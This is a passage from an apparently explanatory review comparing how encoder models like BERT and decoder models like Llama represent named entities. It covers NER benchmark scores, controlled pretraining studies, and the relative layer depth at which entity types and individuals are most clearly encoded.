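| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.4 |

BERT-base matched a decoder about 70 times its size on CoNLL-2003 and beat it on OntoNotes. BERT's access to later words may compensate for its small size. But the models also differ in training data and tokenisers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, controlled for these differences by training models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on the same text, either to recover hidden words or to predict the next one. After fine-tuning on three NER datasets, the next-word models matched the hidden-word models on average and were clearly better at 610 million parameters. This suggests that predicting the next word teaches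 a model as much about names as recovering hidden words does. But all the models could attend in both directions during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't suggest that a frozen decoder represents names equally well.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced pairs of encoders and decoders with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Probing every layer of both models in a pair would give a fairer comparison of where entity types appear.

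### Comparing depths with BERT

The models have different numbers of layers, so it is natural to compare positions as a share of the total:

| Target | Model | Where it is clearest | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a name | Llama-3.2-1B | Near its best from layer 1 of 16 | 6% |
| Which individual | Llama-2-7B | Layers 6–8 of 32 | 19–25% |
| Which type, by cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Block 17 of 32 | 53% |
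| Which type, by probe (CoNLL-2003) | Seven decoders | Varies | 43–75% |
| Name and type together | BERT-large | Layer 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Name and type together | BERT-base | Layer 9 of 12 | 75% |

The best layers for types are broadly similar in decoders and BERT, around or above the middle and usually before the last. The match is loose, because Liu and colleagues' BERT scores barely changed between layers 8 and 11, and the decoder studies used different probes and labels. There is no comparable BERT result for individuals, so the early peak in Llama-2 could be due to the decoder model or to testing for individuals rather than types.

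Relative depth can also be misleading. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way up Llama-2-7B but two-thirds of the way up BERT-base, although a word has been through eight rounds of attention in both. If identifying "Georgia" takes a fixed number of rounds, it will seem to happen earlier in models with more layers. Busigin and Pinter found something similar for joining the pieces of a split word, where the number of layers needed depended on how a model represents word positions, not on its size.

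The trends with size are too weak to predict how the strongest current models would perform. In Popovič and Färber's study, F1 for types on CoNLL-2003 rose only from 94.0% in the smallest GPT-2 to 96.4% in the largest Pythia, and it followed the length of the vectors more closely than the number of parameters. In the *ToMMeR* comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 3-billion one on all three datasets. Testing the largest closed models would require access to their internal vectors, which their developers don't generally provide.
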